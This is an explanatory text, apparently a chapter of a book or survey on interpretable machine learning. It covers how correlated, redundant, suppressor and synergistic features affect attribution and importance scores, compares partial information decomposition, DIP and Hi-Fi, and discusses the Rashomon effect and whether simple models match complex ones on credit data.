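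Another approach is to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tests five transformations with 16 attribution methods. Most of the transformations whiten the features, which means making them uncorrelated and giving them equal variance. Averaged over methods and tasks, three of the five made the explanations almost as good as those for images without correlated backgrounds. However, the gains were inconsistent across methods, and a new classifier was trained on each transformed dataset. Whitening may therefore help a lender build its next classifier, but it can't explain a decision that the current one has already made.

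### Is a score for a suppressor an error?

The benchmark counts any importance outside the signal as a mistake. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) defend this standard in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Under the standard, which they call the statistical association property, a method may mark a feature as important only if the feature is related to the class. They argue that people use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, make discoveries, or find out what to change, and that all these uses assume such a relation.

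The other view is that an attribution should describe the model. The classifier does subtract x<sub>2</sub>, and an attribution of zero would hide that. One of the axioms behind integrated gradients is similar. It states that if two inputs differ in only one feature and get different predictions, that feature must have a nonzero attribution. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 2) differ only in x<sub>2</sub>, and the classifier gives them scores of 1 and −1, so the predictions differ. The axiom therefore requires a nonzero attribution for x<sub>2</sub>, which the statistical association property forbids. No method can satisfy both, so a benchmark built on either requirement can't settle which is right.

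Haufe and colleagues reply that the phrase "using a feature" is doubtful. Across real cases, the output x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> is independent of x<sub>2</sub>, because the subtraction removes the noise completely. A hiring model might likewise give sex a weight to cancel its influence on another feature, and a regulator who saw only the attribution could mistake this for discrimination. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about image classifiers, where attributions alone cannot show whether a model uses a watermark to cancel noise or as a shortcut to the answer.

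For a single decision, the model-based view still seems better. If a clerk enters x<sub>2</sub> as 4 when it should be 2, a case with x<sub>1</sub> = 3 gets the wrong class, and the person affected needs to know that x<sub>2</sub> was the cause. The score becomes misleading when people read it as a fact about the world. The Court of Justice suggested showing customers how different data would have changed their result, but Wilming and colleagues prove that in their example the smallest change that reverses the decision always involves the suppressor. A customer who made that change would get a different score but be no more likely to repay. How often people make this mistake is less certain, since the benchmark paper states a belief that users assume a relation to the class but does not test it on users. Haufe and colleagues accept that a regulator, a physician and a developer may need different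 explanations, which leaves room for both kinds of score if each is clearly labelled.

### Two signs of redundancy

The duplicated income feature suggests retraining the classifier from different starting weights as a test, then comparing the attributions and decisions. Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, gives the weights of both copies the same correction at every step, so the difference between them never changes. Training from (0.5, −0.5) ends at (2.5, 1.5), and training from (−1, 1) ends at (1, 3). The attributions differ between the two runs, but every decision is the same.

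When two features are nearly identical, the training data determine their combined weight much more precisely than how that weight is split between them. In ordinary linear regression with two equally scaled features whose correlation is 0.99, the random error in the difference between their weights is about 14 times the error in their sum. Refitting the model to a fresh sample of applicants will therefore shift weight between the two features but hardly change the prediction for anyone whose two values agree.

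To use this sign, an analyst has to compare the classifiers' decisions on the same applicants, not just their accuracy. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree about 20% of applicants, and their attributions may then differ because their rules do, as often happens within a Rashomon set. Some attribution methods also rely on random sampling, so running them twice on one classifier can show whether sampling, rather than redundancy, explains the difference. Stable attributions do not rule out redundancy, since ridge training gives (2, 2) every time.

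The other sign is that features matter only as a group. Each copy of income has a leave-one-out importance of zero, but the two together have an importance of 40 points. Features that need each other show the opposite pattern, where the separate importances add up to more than the joint importance. In the suppressor example, x<sub>1</sub> has an importance of 50 points and x<sub>2</sub> has 31, but the pair has only 50, because neither is much use without the other. A large group can contain both effects, which then partly cancel, and separating them requires information decomposition methods.

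With a hundred features, there are far too many groups to test them all, as in the search for short reasons. Testing only pairs isn't enough, because if income appears three times, removing any two copies still has no effect.

### Importance for groups, additions and shared signals

In *grouped importance*, the analyst first groups the features, either from knowledge of the subject or by clustering correlated features. The analyst then removes all the features in a group, or shuffles them together so that each applicant receives, for example, another applicant's complete set of income figures. This gives one score for "income", the kind of reason the first lender's applicant could use. However, redundant features aren't always correlated. If a feature's values lie symmetrically around zero, its correlation with its square is zero, even though the feature completely determines the square.

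*Conditional importance* measures what a feature adds to all the others. Ordinary permutation importance shuffles monthly income by itself, which produces applicants whose monthly and annual incomes contradict each other. The conditional version draws the replacement only from values that fit the applicant's other features. If another feature is an exact copy, only the true value fits, so the score is zero. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) proves that this score equals leave-one-out importance under squared-error loss. Both are the variance that remains in the prediction once all the other features are known.

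When two normally distributed features each have variance 1 and a weight of 2, and their correlation is r, the variance of one feature's contribution to the score once the other is known is 4(1 − r²). This falls from 4 when the features are independent to 0.76 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.99, while the variance of the pair's combined contribution rises from 8 to almost 16. Conditional importance, which is based on the remaining variance of each feature, is therefore a poor guide to the reason for a decision. It does suit a lender that wants to shorten its application form, provided the lender recomputes the importance scores after dropping each question.

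Du and colleagues propose a different measure for that purpose. They first make the features independent using optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another while changing the values as little as possible overall. They then compute the importance of each independent feature and assign it to the original features according to how strongly each one varies with it. In their example with two identical features, each copy gets the full (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>)² times the variance of u. For the lender, with weights that sum to 4 and a variance of 1, each copy gets 16, whether the weights are (4, 0), (2, 2) or (10, −6).

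The result depends on the transformation, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. For normally distributed features in a linear model, their measure reduces to a classical formula that divides the total among the features. With a correlation of 0.99 and weights of 2, each feature gets about 8, half of what exact copies get in their example. The formula also credits features the prediction doesn't need. In a model with two features, one with zero weight still gets 32% of the total if its correlation with the other is 0.8. The formula doesn't solve the suppressor problem either, since x<sub>2</sub> in the earlier example would get 40% if the signal were normally distributed with the same variance. Du and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't show that a feature is indispensable, and these cases suggest treating the score as a measure of which features share in a signal.

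Janssen and colleagues handle both examples better by working on one feature at a time. To score a feature, they remove everything in the other features that depends on it, then measure how much predictive power they gain by adding the feature. Removing monthly income from annual income leaves nothing, so adding monthly income gains the full 40 points, and the same holds the other way round. Removing x<sub>2</sub> from x<sub>1</sub> leaves the pure signal, so x<sub>2</sub> scores zero. Their proof that the scores have these properties in general assumes normally distributed data. Their method also trains new models for each feature, because it is meant to explain the data. It could show the lender that income predicts repayment, but not whether the existing classifier approved a particular applicant because of her income.

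## Can redundancy and interaction be measured separately?

Features in a group may carry the same information (redundancy) or provide some information only in combination (interaction), and the two effects can cancel out. Researchers who want to measure them separately usually start from *mutual information*, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Mutual information is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty of a class Y is H(Y) = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of the possible classes. If half of all applicants repay, H(Y) is 1 bit. A feature that perfectly predicts repayment has 1 bit of mutual information with the class, and an unrelated feature has none. Mutual information is zero only if two variables are independent, so it detects links that correlation can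 miss, such as the one between a feature and its square.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide what two features tell about the class into four parts. R is redundant information, which either feature supplies. U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub> are unique information, which only one of them supplies. S is synergy, which appears only when the features are taken together. This *partial information decomposition* has to satisfy three equations:

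I(X<sub>1</sub>; Y) = R + U<sub>1</sub>

I(X<sub>2</sub>; Y) = R + U<sub>2</sub>

I(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>; Y) = R + U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub> + S

The equations show why common importance scores disagree. Scoring a feature alone corresponds to R + U<sub>1</sub>, which leaves out the synergy. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral, 2021) points out that a feature adds U<sub>1</sub> + S once the other feature is known. Leave-one-out importance works in this second way, which excludes R, so it gave each copy of income a score of zero.

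But there are four unknowns and only three equations. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives R − S, so ordinary information theory determines only the difference between redundancy and synergy. If the difference is zero, the features may have neither or equal amounts of both. To measure each one, we need a separate definition of R.

### Copies, exclusive-or and AND

Williams and Beer's definition finds how much information each feature gives about a class and keeps the smaller amount. R is the average of these minimums over all classes. The table applies this definition to three cases. In all three, each feature is 0 or 1 equally often, and in the last two, the features are also independent of each other.

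| Class | Bits from one feature | Bits from both | Redundant | Unique (each) | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features are copies of the class | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or: 1 if the features differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND: 1 if both features are 1 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

If there are only two countries and a fraud filter flags a payment whenever the buyer's country differs from the card's country, the filter computes exclusive-or. Knowing only one of the payment's two country values doesn't help predict whether the filter will flag it.

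An example of AND is a lender that approves only applicants with both a job and a clean record. A quarter of applicants qualify, so the decision has 0.811 bits of uncertainty. Applicants without a job are always refused, while those with one have an even chance of approval. Knowing whether an applicant has a job leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so employment provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information. The record provides as much information as employment about each outcome, so the definition counts all 0.311 bits as redundant.

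The first two rows hold for any definition of R, as long as no part is negative. In the AND row, the equations require only that S exceed R by 0.189 bits, so R could be anything from 0 to 0.311, with S between 0.189 and 0.5. One rival definition counts only what the two features have in common with each other. A job and a clean record are independent here, so under that definition R is 0, each feature has 0.311 bits of unique information, and S is 0.189.

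### Rival definitions of redundancy

The best-known objection to Williams and Beer's measure concerns a class that records two unrelated facts. Suppose a lender sorts files into four classes by whether the applicant owns a home and whether she has a degree, and the two facts are independent. Each fact supplies 1 of the 2 bits. The measure gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although it seems obvious that the facts share no information. This happens because the measure compares only amounts of information, and the two facts provide equal amounts of different information about each class.

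*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposed a geometric replacement, and many others followed. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Their results can differ greatly. In one example from *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026), three measures gave the same two variables a redundancy of about 0.42, 0.21 and 0 bits.

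A better definition is unlikely to settle this, because the properties people want are incompatible. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) identifies three such properties, each extending a standard property of ordinary information theory. One is that no part may be negative. Any two can hold together, but not all three, even with only two features.

With three features, the parts may not add up to the total. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) discusses two independent bits and their exclusive-or, with a target that records all three. The target has only 2 bits of uncertainty, since any two of the bits determine the third. But each bit can be read directly or worked out from the other two, which makes three separate bits of redundancy, and under the usual assumptions the parts add up to more than the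 2 bits available.

For two features, an analyst can report a range instead of choosing a definition. If a definition allows no negative parts, redundancy can't exceed the smaller of the two features' separate amounts of information, and synergy is at least the joint amount minus both separate amounts. The AND rule therefore has at least 0.189 bits of synergy under every such definition.

### Splitting Shapley values

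Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations*, use similar labels for a different calculation, which works on the SHAP values of a trained model. They collect a feature's SHAP values for all observations into one long vector. For each pair of features, they build a second vector from the SHAP interaction values, which measure how much one feature's contribution changes when the other is present. They then split the feature's vector in three steps:

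1. Synergy is the part that runs parallel to the interaction vector.
2. Redundancy is the part of the remainder that runs parallel to the other feature's own remainder.
3. Independence is whatever is left.

The squared lengths of the three parts, as shares of the whole vector's squared length, always add up to 100%.

Ittner and colleagues test this on 1,000 artificial observations with five features, where x<sub>3</sub> is an exact copy of x<sub>2</sub>. The model computes sin(2πx<sub>1</sub>) · sin(π(x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub>)) + x<sub>4</sub> + x<sub>5</sub>. The method measures x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> as 100% redundant with each other, and x<sub>4</sub> and x<sub>5</sub> as 100% independent of every other feature. The synergy of x<sub>1</sub> with x<sub>2</sub> is 100%, but the synergy of x<sub>2</sub> with x<sub>1</sub> is 79%, and the remaining 21% counts as independence.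 This is odd, because x<sub>2</sub> affects the output only through a product with a function of x<sub>1</sub>. They explain that the copy limits how much x<sub>2</sub> can contribute. If so, redundancy with one feature has changed the measured synergy with another, and the two measurements are not fully separate.

A suppressor causes a more serious problem. In the earlier example, x<sub>1</sub> was a signal plus noise, x<sub>2</sub> was the noise alone, and the classifier computed x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>. If SHAP fills in missing features independently, as many versions do, the attributions are x<sub>1</sub> and −x<sub>2</sub>, with no interaction. These two vectors point in largely opposite directions, and by the paper's formula each feature is 80% redundant with the other. Yet without x<sub>2</sub>, accuracy would fall from 100% to 69%. In this method, two features are redundant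 to the extent that their attributions rise and fall together or in opposition, which doesn't guarantee that either feature can replace the other.

### Splitting predictive power

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, propose a method called DIP that measures how much of the target's variance a set of features can explain. This is the set's predictive power. For two features, or two groups, it has four parts:

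power together = power of first alone + power of second alone + interaction + dependence

To find the interaction part, the analyst fits a second model of the form g<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + g<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>). This model can use both features, but the effect of one can't depend on the value of the other. The interaction part is whatever the full model explains beyond this second model, and the dependence part accounts for the remaining difference. König and colleagues prove that the split is unique under mild conditions.

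Exam scores illustrate this. Half the students do each activity. In the first and third rows, three quarters of the students do both activities or neither, but in the second row only a quarter do.

| Points in the exam | First alone | Second alone | Interaction | Dependence | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for homework plus 4 for ten hours' study | 9 | 9 | 0 | −6 | 12 |
| 4 for homework plus 2 for a review session | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | 3 |
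| 7 for homework, study or both, otherwise −1 | 9 | 9 | +3 | −6 | 15 |

In the first row, homework and study overlap, so each can partly replace the other. In the second row, the review session adds two points, but most students who attend it have skipped their homework, so attenders and non-attenders both average 3 points. Attendance is therefore informative only when we also know whether a student did the homework.

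Interaction and dependence can also cancel completely. König and colleagues construct two datasets in which each feature alone explains half the variance and both together explain all of it. In one, the features are independent and do not interact. In the other, interaction adds 26% of the variance and dependence takes 26% away. Any importance score based only on these shares of explained variance, including leave-one-out, is the same for both datasets. A common practice is to give each pair of features one signed score, positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses a class that is the parity of three bits to prove that no single number can encode unique, redundant and synergistic contributions.

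On real data, DIP changes the interpretation of several leave-one-out scores. In a dataset of 6,496 wines rated for quality, citric acidity was one of the best predictors on its own, but its leave-one-out score made it look irrelevant because other features, especially volatile acidity, carried much of the same information. Residual sugar had one of the highest leave-one-out scores but predicted little by itself, with a correlation of only −0.03 with quality. Sugary wines tend to be dense, and denser wines tend to be rated lower. Among wines of similar density, the average correlation between sugar and quality rose to 0.17.

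In data on house prices from 20,433 Californian districts, longitude and latitude had the highest scores, mostly because of interaction. Proximity to the ocean was a useful predictor on its own but added little information once the coordinates were known.

DIP requires fitting three more models for each feature or group, and each of these analyses took about ten minutes on a laptop. Because it fits new models, it measures the role of features in the data, which Du and colleagues call statistical importance, and not how a lender's current classifier uses them.

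### Two meanings of synergy

Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, object that DIP's dependence part mixes redundancy with synergy. The exam table supports this objection, since dependence is −6 in the first row, where the features overlap, and +0.75 in the second, where each makes the other more useful. If a feature overlaps with some features and is more useful alongside others, redundancy and synergy can cancel inside the dependence part. König and colleagues split this part further, into how well each feature predicts the other's effect and how the two effects vary together. But the second component can be positive or negative, so it doesn't isolate synergy.

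The alternative, Hi-Fi, measures how much a feature reduces the prediction error when the model already has some other set of features. The analyst searches for the sets that make this gain smallest and largest. The smallest gain is the feature's unique contribution. Redundancy is the gain with no other features minus the smallest gain, and synergy is the largest gain minus the gain with no other features. The search also identifies which features are responsible for the redundancy and synergy. On the wine data, using linear regression, Hi-Fi again found the main synergy between density and residual sugar.

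Hi-Fi has the opposite weakness, which its authors acknowledge. It puts suppressors and true interactions together as synergy, while DIP keeps them apart:

| Case | Partial information decomposition | DIP | Hi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of income | Redundancy | Negative dependence | Redundancy |
| Signal plus noise, and the noise alone | Synergy | Positive dependence | Synergy |
| Exclusive-or | Synergy | Interaction | Synergy |

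The difference in the second and third rows matters for explaining decisions. A suppressor leaves the rule additive, so a lender can still give each feature its own number of points, which is impossible with exclusive-or. DIP is therefore the better choice for finding out whether a rule needs combined conditions, and Hi-Fi for finding which features overlap. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues call the methods complementary.

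All these scores describe a whole dataset. *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (2025) extends Hi-Fi to single predictions, giving each case its own unique, redundant and synergistic scores, which average to the global ones. These are closer to what an applicant needs, but they measure only how much features cooperated in her case. She would still need to know what the combination meant.

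### When can a feature be dropped?

An analyst can drop a feature without losing information if its unique information and its synergy with the other features are both zero. High redundancy alone does not make a feature safe to drop. In the AND example, all the information that each feature provides on its own is redundant under Williams and Beer's measure, yet dropping either feature loses 0.5 of the 0.811 bits.

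When redundancy is high and the other two parts are close to zero, as with copies of income, the case for a shorter explanation is strong. The first lender could drop most of its income features, retrain, and explain future approvals using the few that remain.

Finding the best set of features to keep is harder. Wollstadt and colleagues add one feature at a time rather than search every subset, each time choosing the feature with the most unique and synergistic information given those already chosen. A strict version of this search would never select a first feature for exclusive-or, because neither feature is informative until the other is in the set.

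### A one-line rule made of pure synergy

A decision can be highly synergistic, so that no feature can be understood alone, and still be easy to explain. Parity is an example. Take twenty independent fair bits and let the class be 1 if an odd number of them are 1. This rule fits in one line, and applying it only requires counting. Yet any nineteen of the bits carry no information about the class, while all twenty determine it, so all of the information is synergy of the highest possible order. Every sufficient reason must list all twenty values, because fixing nineteen leaves each class with a probability of 50%.

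Synergy is higher for parity than for a rule with no pattern. Suppose a coin toss decided the answer for each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. Knowing nineteen of the twenty input bits would leave two possible inputs, which have the same answer about half the time, so the nineteen bits would supply about half a bit of information about the answer. The twenty-way synergy is then at most about half a bit, compared with a full bit for parity, although only parity has a short rule.

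Real data contain milder cases. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues applied Hi-Fi to 4,752,682 simulated detector records of protons and pions. Momentum alone gave little information about a particle's type, but it showed strong synergy with velocity because the two together determine mass, and protons are heavier than pions. In the housing data, longitude and latitude interact because together they give a location.

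Synergy also depends on how the features are recorded. If the fraud filter had a single feature for whether the two countries match, its decisions would be the same, but that feature would supply the whole bit and there would be no synergy.

A rule can be hard to follow even when its features don't interact. For example, a score could be the sum of the effects of a hundred independent features, each with its own irregular curve. DIP would show no interaction or dependence, but few people could keep track of a hundred curves.

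Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, conjecture that how hard a task is for a language model depends on its "synergistic depth", roughly how much the answer depends on considering several pieces of information jointly. They argue that synergistic targets are hard for networks to learn because no single input provides much signal for training, and cite parity as an example. They may well be right about learning, but parity is still easy to explain.

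### Finite data and too many terms

The examples calculate bits from known probabilities. In practice, the analyst has to estimate those probabilities from data, and small samples produce apparent synergy where none exists. Suppose a lender has 10,000 past applicants and ten yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with repayment. The features define 1,024 types of applicant, with about ten people in each, and by chance some types will have repaid more often than others. If the analyst calculates information directly from these counts, the ten features appear to supply about 0.08 bits together but almost nothing separately, and the difference looks like synergy. DIP reduces this problem by measuring predictive power on data that was not used to train the models.

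Hi-Fi can only detect synergy that its fitted model can represent. Linear regression can't represent exclusive-or, for example, so a linear version of Hi-Fi would miss all of the synergy in it. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several kinds of model.

The full decomposition also quickly becomes unmanageable as features are added, because it has a term for every way that groups of features can overlap. Two features have 4 terms, three have 18, four have 166, five have 7,579 and six have 7,828,352. Riedl and Rosas consider it intractable with six or more features, far fewer than the lender's hundred features.

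They list several ways around this, such as calculating only selected terms or using O-information, a summary that gives the net balance between redundancy and synergy. The two can still cancel in that balance. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that such summaries can't show whether a particular feature is involved.

*A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) avoids the full list by adding features in random order and recording each one's gain. When two features are redundant, whichever is added first produces most of the gain, whereas when they are synergistic, performance improves mainly once both are present.

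Another common shortcut is to decompose the information in every pair or triplet of features and combine the results. This can work well when interactions involve only a few features at a time, but it would find no information when the class is the parity of twenty bits, because no three of those bits carry any information about the class.

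## Does a simpler model decide as well?

An analyst can't measure every overlap and interaction among a hundred features, but she can test more directly whether a task needs a complicated rule. She sets some past cases aside and uses the rest to train the most accurate classifiers she can and to search for the best model that is small enough to read. She then compares all the models on the cases she set aside. If the readable model is right about as often as the others, the task has a short solution, even if the large classifier's weights are hard to interpret.

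The comparison has to use new cases because a complicated model can memorise the old ones. A big enough decision tree gets every training case right by giving each applicant a separate branch. The analyst also has to decide what counts as readable. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts a model as readable if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Such models include short decision trees and small *generalised additive models*, which give each feature its own curve and add up the resulting points.

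### Many models, about equally good

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) observed that a dataset usually has several different models that perform about as well as the best one, which improves the search's chances of success. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five features out of 30 for a linear regression, and he noted that many of the resulting equations generally have errors within 1% of the lowest. His three example equations use 14 different features between them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He called this variety of good models the *Rashomon effect*, after the Japanese film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same incident.

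Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a precise definition. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the average loss of a model f on the training data, and f* the model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set with tolerance θ is

R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}.

If the best model misclassifies 28% of the training cases and θ is 5 percentage points, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 33%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of F in the set.

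### The argument for a simple model

Semenova and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains simple models. They make two assumptions:

1. Every good complicated model has a simple model close to it, within a distance δ. The distance measures how much the outputs of the two models differ.
2. The loss changes smoothly, so two models within δ of each other differ in loss by at most K·δ, for some fixed number K.

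Suppose K is 1, δ is 0.03 and θ is 0.05. There is a simple model within 0.03 of the best complicated model, and its loss is at most 0.03 higher. That is less than θ, so the simple model is in the Rashomon set too. A larger set can contain more separate regions of this kind, each with at least one simple model. Many of the losses that training programs minimise satisfy the second assumption, but the plain error rate does not, because a tiny change in a score near the threshold can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

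The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, which is close to the conclusion itself. Semenova and colleagues support it with results from approximation theory. One result covers simple models that divide the inputs into N regions and give the same answer throughout each region. The guaranteed error for a smooth function of d features shrinks in proportion to N<sup>−1/d</sup>. Halving it therefore takes 2<sup>d</sup> times as many regions, which is 1,024 times for ten features and over eight million times for 23. Real tasks may need far fewer regions, but the result doesn't guarantee a very small model. "Simple" in these theorems only means that the model comes from a smaller class.

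The same paper also considers an artificial case where the simple class is a random sample of the complicated one. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random sample of 526 will include a good one with a probability above 99%. But even the large Rashomon ratios that the paper estimates from real data are only about 10<sup>−37</sup> to 10<sup>−38</sup> percent. At those ratios, a random sample would need more than 10<sup>39</sup> models to give the same assurance. A class of simple models may be much more likely than a random sample to include a good one, but this calculation doesn't show that.

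The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. Semenova and colleagues estimated the Rashomon ratio for each of 38 public datasets by sampling decision trees of depth seven. They then ran five learning algorithms on each dataset, ranging from logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and single trees to random forests. When the ratio was large, the accuracies of all five algorithms were within about five percentage points of each other, and each algorithm did about as well on new cases as on the training cases. When the ratio was small, the algorithms sometimes performed similarly and sometimes very differently. This may partly be because correlated features make the ratio look smaller than it should.

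Estimating the ratio takes a lot of computation, but running five standard algorithms does not. *Interpretable Machine Learning* therefore repeats a rule of thumb: if very different algorithms perform similarly, a simple and accurate model may well exist. Similar performance is a reason to search for such a model, but only finding one proves that it exists.

### Must an accurate model be complicated?

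Breiman discovered the Rashomon effect in machine learning but thought that simple models would usually lose. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote, and he called the conflict the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, since it is a Herculean task to trace how a hundred trees reached a majority vote. He compared the two on ten datasets, including these six:

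| Dataset | Forest's error | Single tree's error |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |
| Shuttle | 0.007% | 0.062% |

The simple model did worse on all ten datasets. On the digits, a neural network designed by hand for the task did better still, with 5.1% error. The table also shows why the tolerance, θ, matters. Semenova and colleagues used 5 percentage points, which would put the breast cancer tree in the same Rashomon set as the forest even though it makes twice as many mistakes. On the shuttle data, the simple model made nine errors in 14,500 test cases and the more complex model made one, a difference that could be trivial or serious depending on the consequences of an error.

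Rudin first objects that Breiman treated the trees produced by his program, CART, as if they were the best trees. CART chooses one condition at a time and never checks whether the finished tree is the best of its size. When it came out in 1984, computers could hardly have done more. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that CART rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, even when researchers rerun it many times on different parts of the data. Newer programs often find accurate small trees within minutes. Breiman's other example of a simple model, linear regression, is also a weak competitor. It forces the predicted risk of reoffending to rise or fall steadily with age, whereas an additive model can let it fall and then level off.

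Rudin's second objection depends on the kind of task. A task is *noisy* if cases with identical features can have different outcomes. For example, two borrowers may have the same credit file, but only one loses her job and defaults. Object recognition has almost no noise, because identical photographs show the same objects. Rudin holds that for most noisy tasks with data in tables, very sparse models do about as well as complicated ones. She concedes that enormous neural networks dominate computer vision and language, so both sides of the dispute agree that simple models do worse on those tasks.

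Breiman's results fit this distinction fairly well. The single tree nearly tied with the forest on diabetes, where both were wrong about a quarter of the time, and did much worse than the forest on letters and digits, whose labels are almost certain. The glass data fit less well, since the forest was wrong 22% of the time and the tree was still eight points worse. But both models' errors there may come from too few examples rather than noise, because there were only 214 pieces of glass to divide among six classes. We can't tell from the table how a better small tree would have done on any of these datasets.

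Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scoring models at Fair, Isaac and Co., also gave Breiman a counterexample at the time. He wrote in a published comment that his models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed the same on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that the company's algorithm was an exception, while Rudin considers it the norm. But a scorecard with 27 characteristics would be hard to fit within the index-card limit, so Hoadley's result is better evidence for additive models than for very short ones.

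### Noise can hide a complicated rule

Rudin and colleagues explain why noise leads analysts to use simpler models. Noise makes a model's measured performance vary more from sample to sample, so a complicated model more easily fits accidents of the training data and then does worse on new cases. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good. They point out that the analyst has to switch even if a complicated process generated the data.

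A simpler model can be almost as accurate as a more complicated one when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a lender's simple rule predicts repayment for a group of unusual applicants who make up 5% of the total. If everyone in the group defaulted, these errors would lower overall accuracy by 5 percentage points. But if 48% of the group repay, a more complicated rule that predicts default for them would be right 52% of the time instead of 48%. Overall accuracy would rise by only 0.2 points, which few tests could detect. The lender would need about 2,500 such applicants, or 50,000 applicants in all, just for the group's repayment rate to be two standard errors below one half.

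A tie on a noisy task therefore shows that a short rule predicts about as well as anything the analyst could learn from her data, but not that people default for only a few reasons. This limitation matters less for explaining a classifier's decision, because a classifier trained on the same data has probably failed to learn the exception too.

### Home equity credit

The best-known example of a successful search for a simpler model uses data from FICO, the American credit scoring company. For a competition in 2018, FICO released records of about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit. Each record has 23 features from the applicant's credit history, and the task is to predict default. Entrants had to explain black-box models because the organisers, according to Rudin and colleagues, believed that no model could be both readable and accurate on these data.

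| Model | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (each corrects the errors of those before it) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model (combines several small scorecards) | 73.8% |
| Decision tree with seven leaves | about 72% |
| Additive model with 11 features | 72.3% |

The first five figures are averages over ten test sets, with a spread of about two points, so their order means little. The seven-leaf tree took 8.1 seconds to find and the 11-feature model 3.15 seconds. A lender could explain any of the tree's decisions by showing one of seven paths, each with at most six conditions.

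The 11-feature model is additive and has no interactions between features, while the tree works entirely through combinations of conditions, yet their accuracy is nearly the same. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether credit risk depends on combinations of features. All the models are wrong about more than a quarter of these applicants, and Rudin and colleagues think the data come from an especially difficult group with a high risk of default.

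### Which features can replace each other?

These models also rely on different features. *Model reliance* is permutation importance expressed as a ratio, the model's loss after shuffling a feature divided by its loss before. A value of 1 means the model doesn't need the feature, and 1.18 means that shuffling raises the loss by 18%. Rudin and colleagues report these values for three features of the FICO data:

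| Model | External risk estimate | Recent credit enquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The support vector machine, another standard classifier, classified 72.7% of applicants correctly. Of the three features, the external risk estimate has the most influence on the boosted trees' predictions but almost none on those of logistic regression, which depend mainly on the share of revolving credit that applicants have used.

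Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici (2019) turned this comparison into a measure called *model class reliance*. It gives the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among the models in the Rashomon set. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model relies on the feature. If both values are close to 1, no good model relies on it much. A range from about 1 to a high value means the feature is useful but other features can take its place, as with duplicated income figures.

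All three features in the table look replaceable, since for each there is a model that barely uses it. This kind of redundancy can hide a simple reason for a decision, and here it appears among features that aren't copies of each other. The external risk estimate presumably summarises much of the same credit history as the other features. But the range doesn't show which features can replace a given one, or that a lender could drop all three at once.

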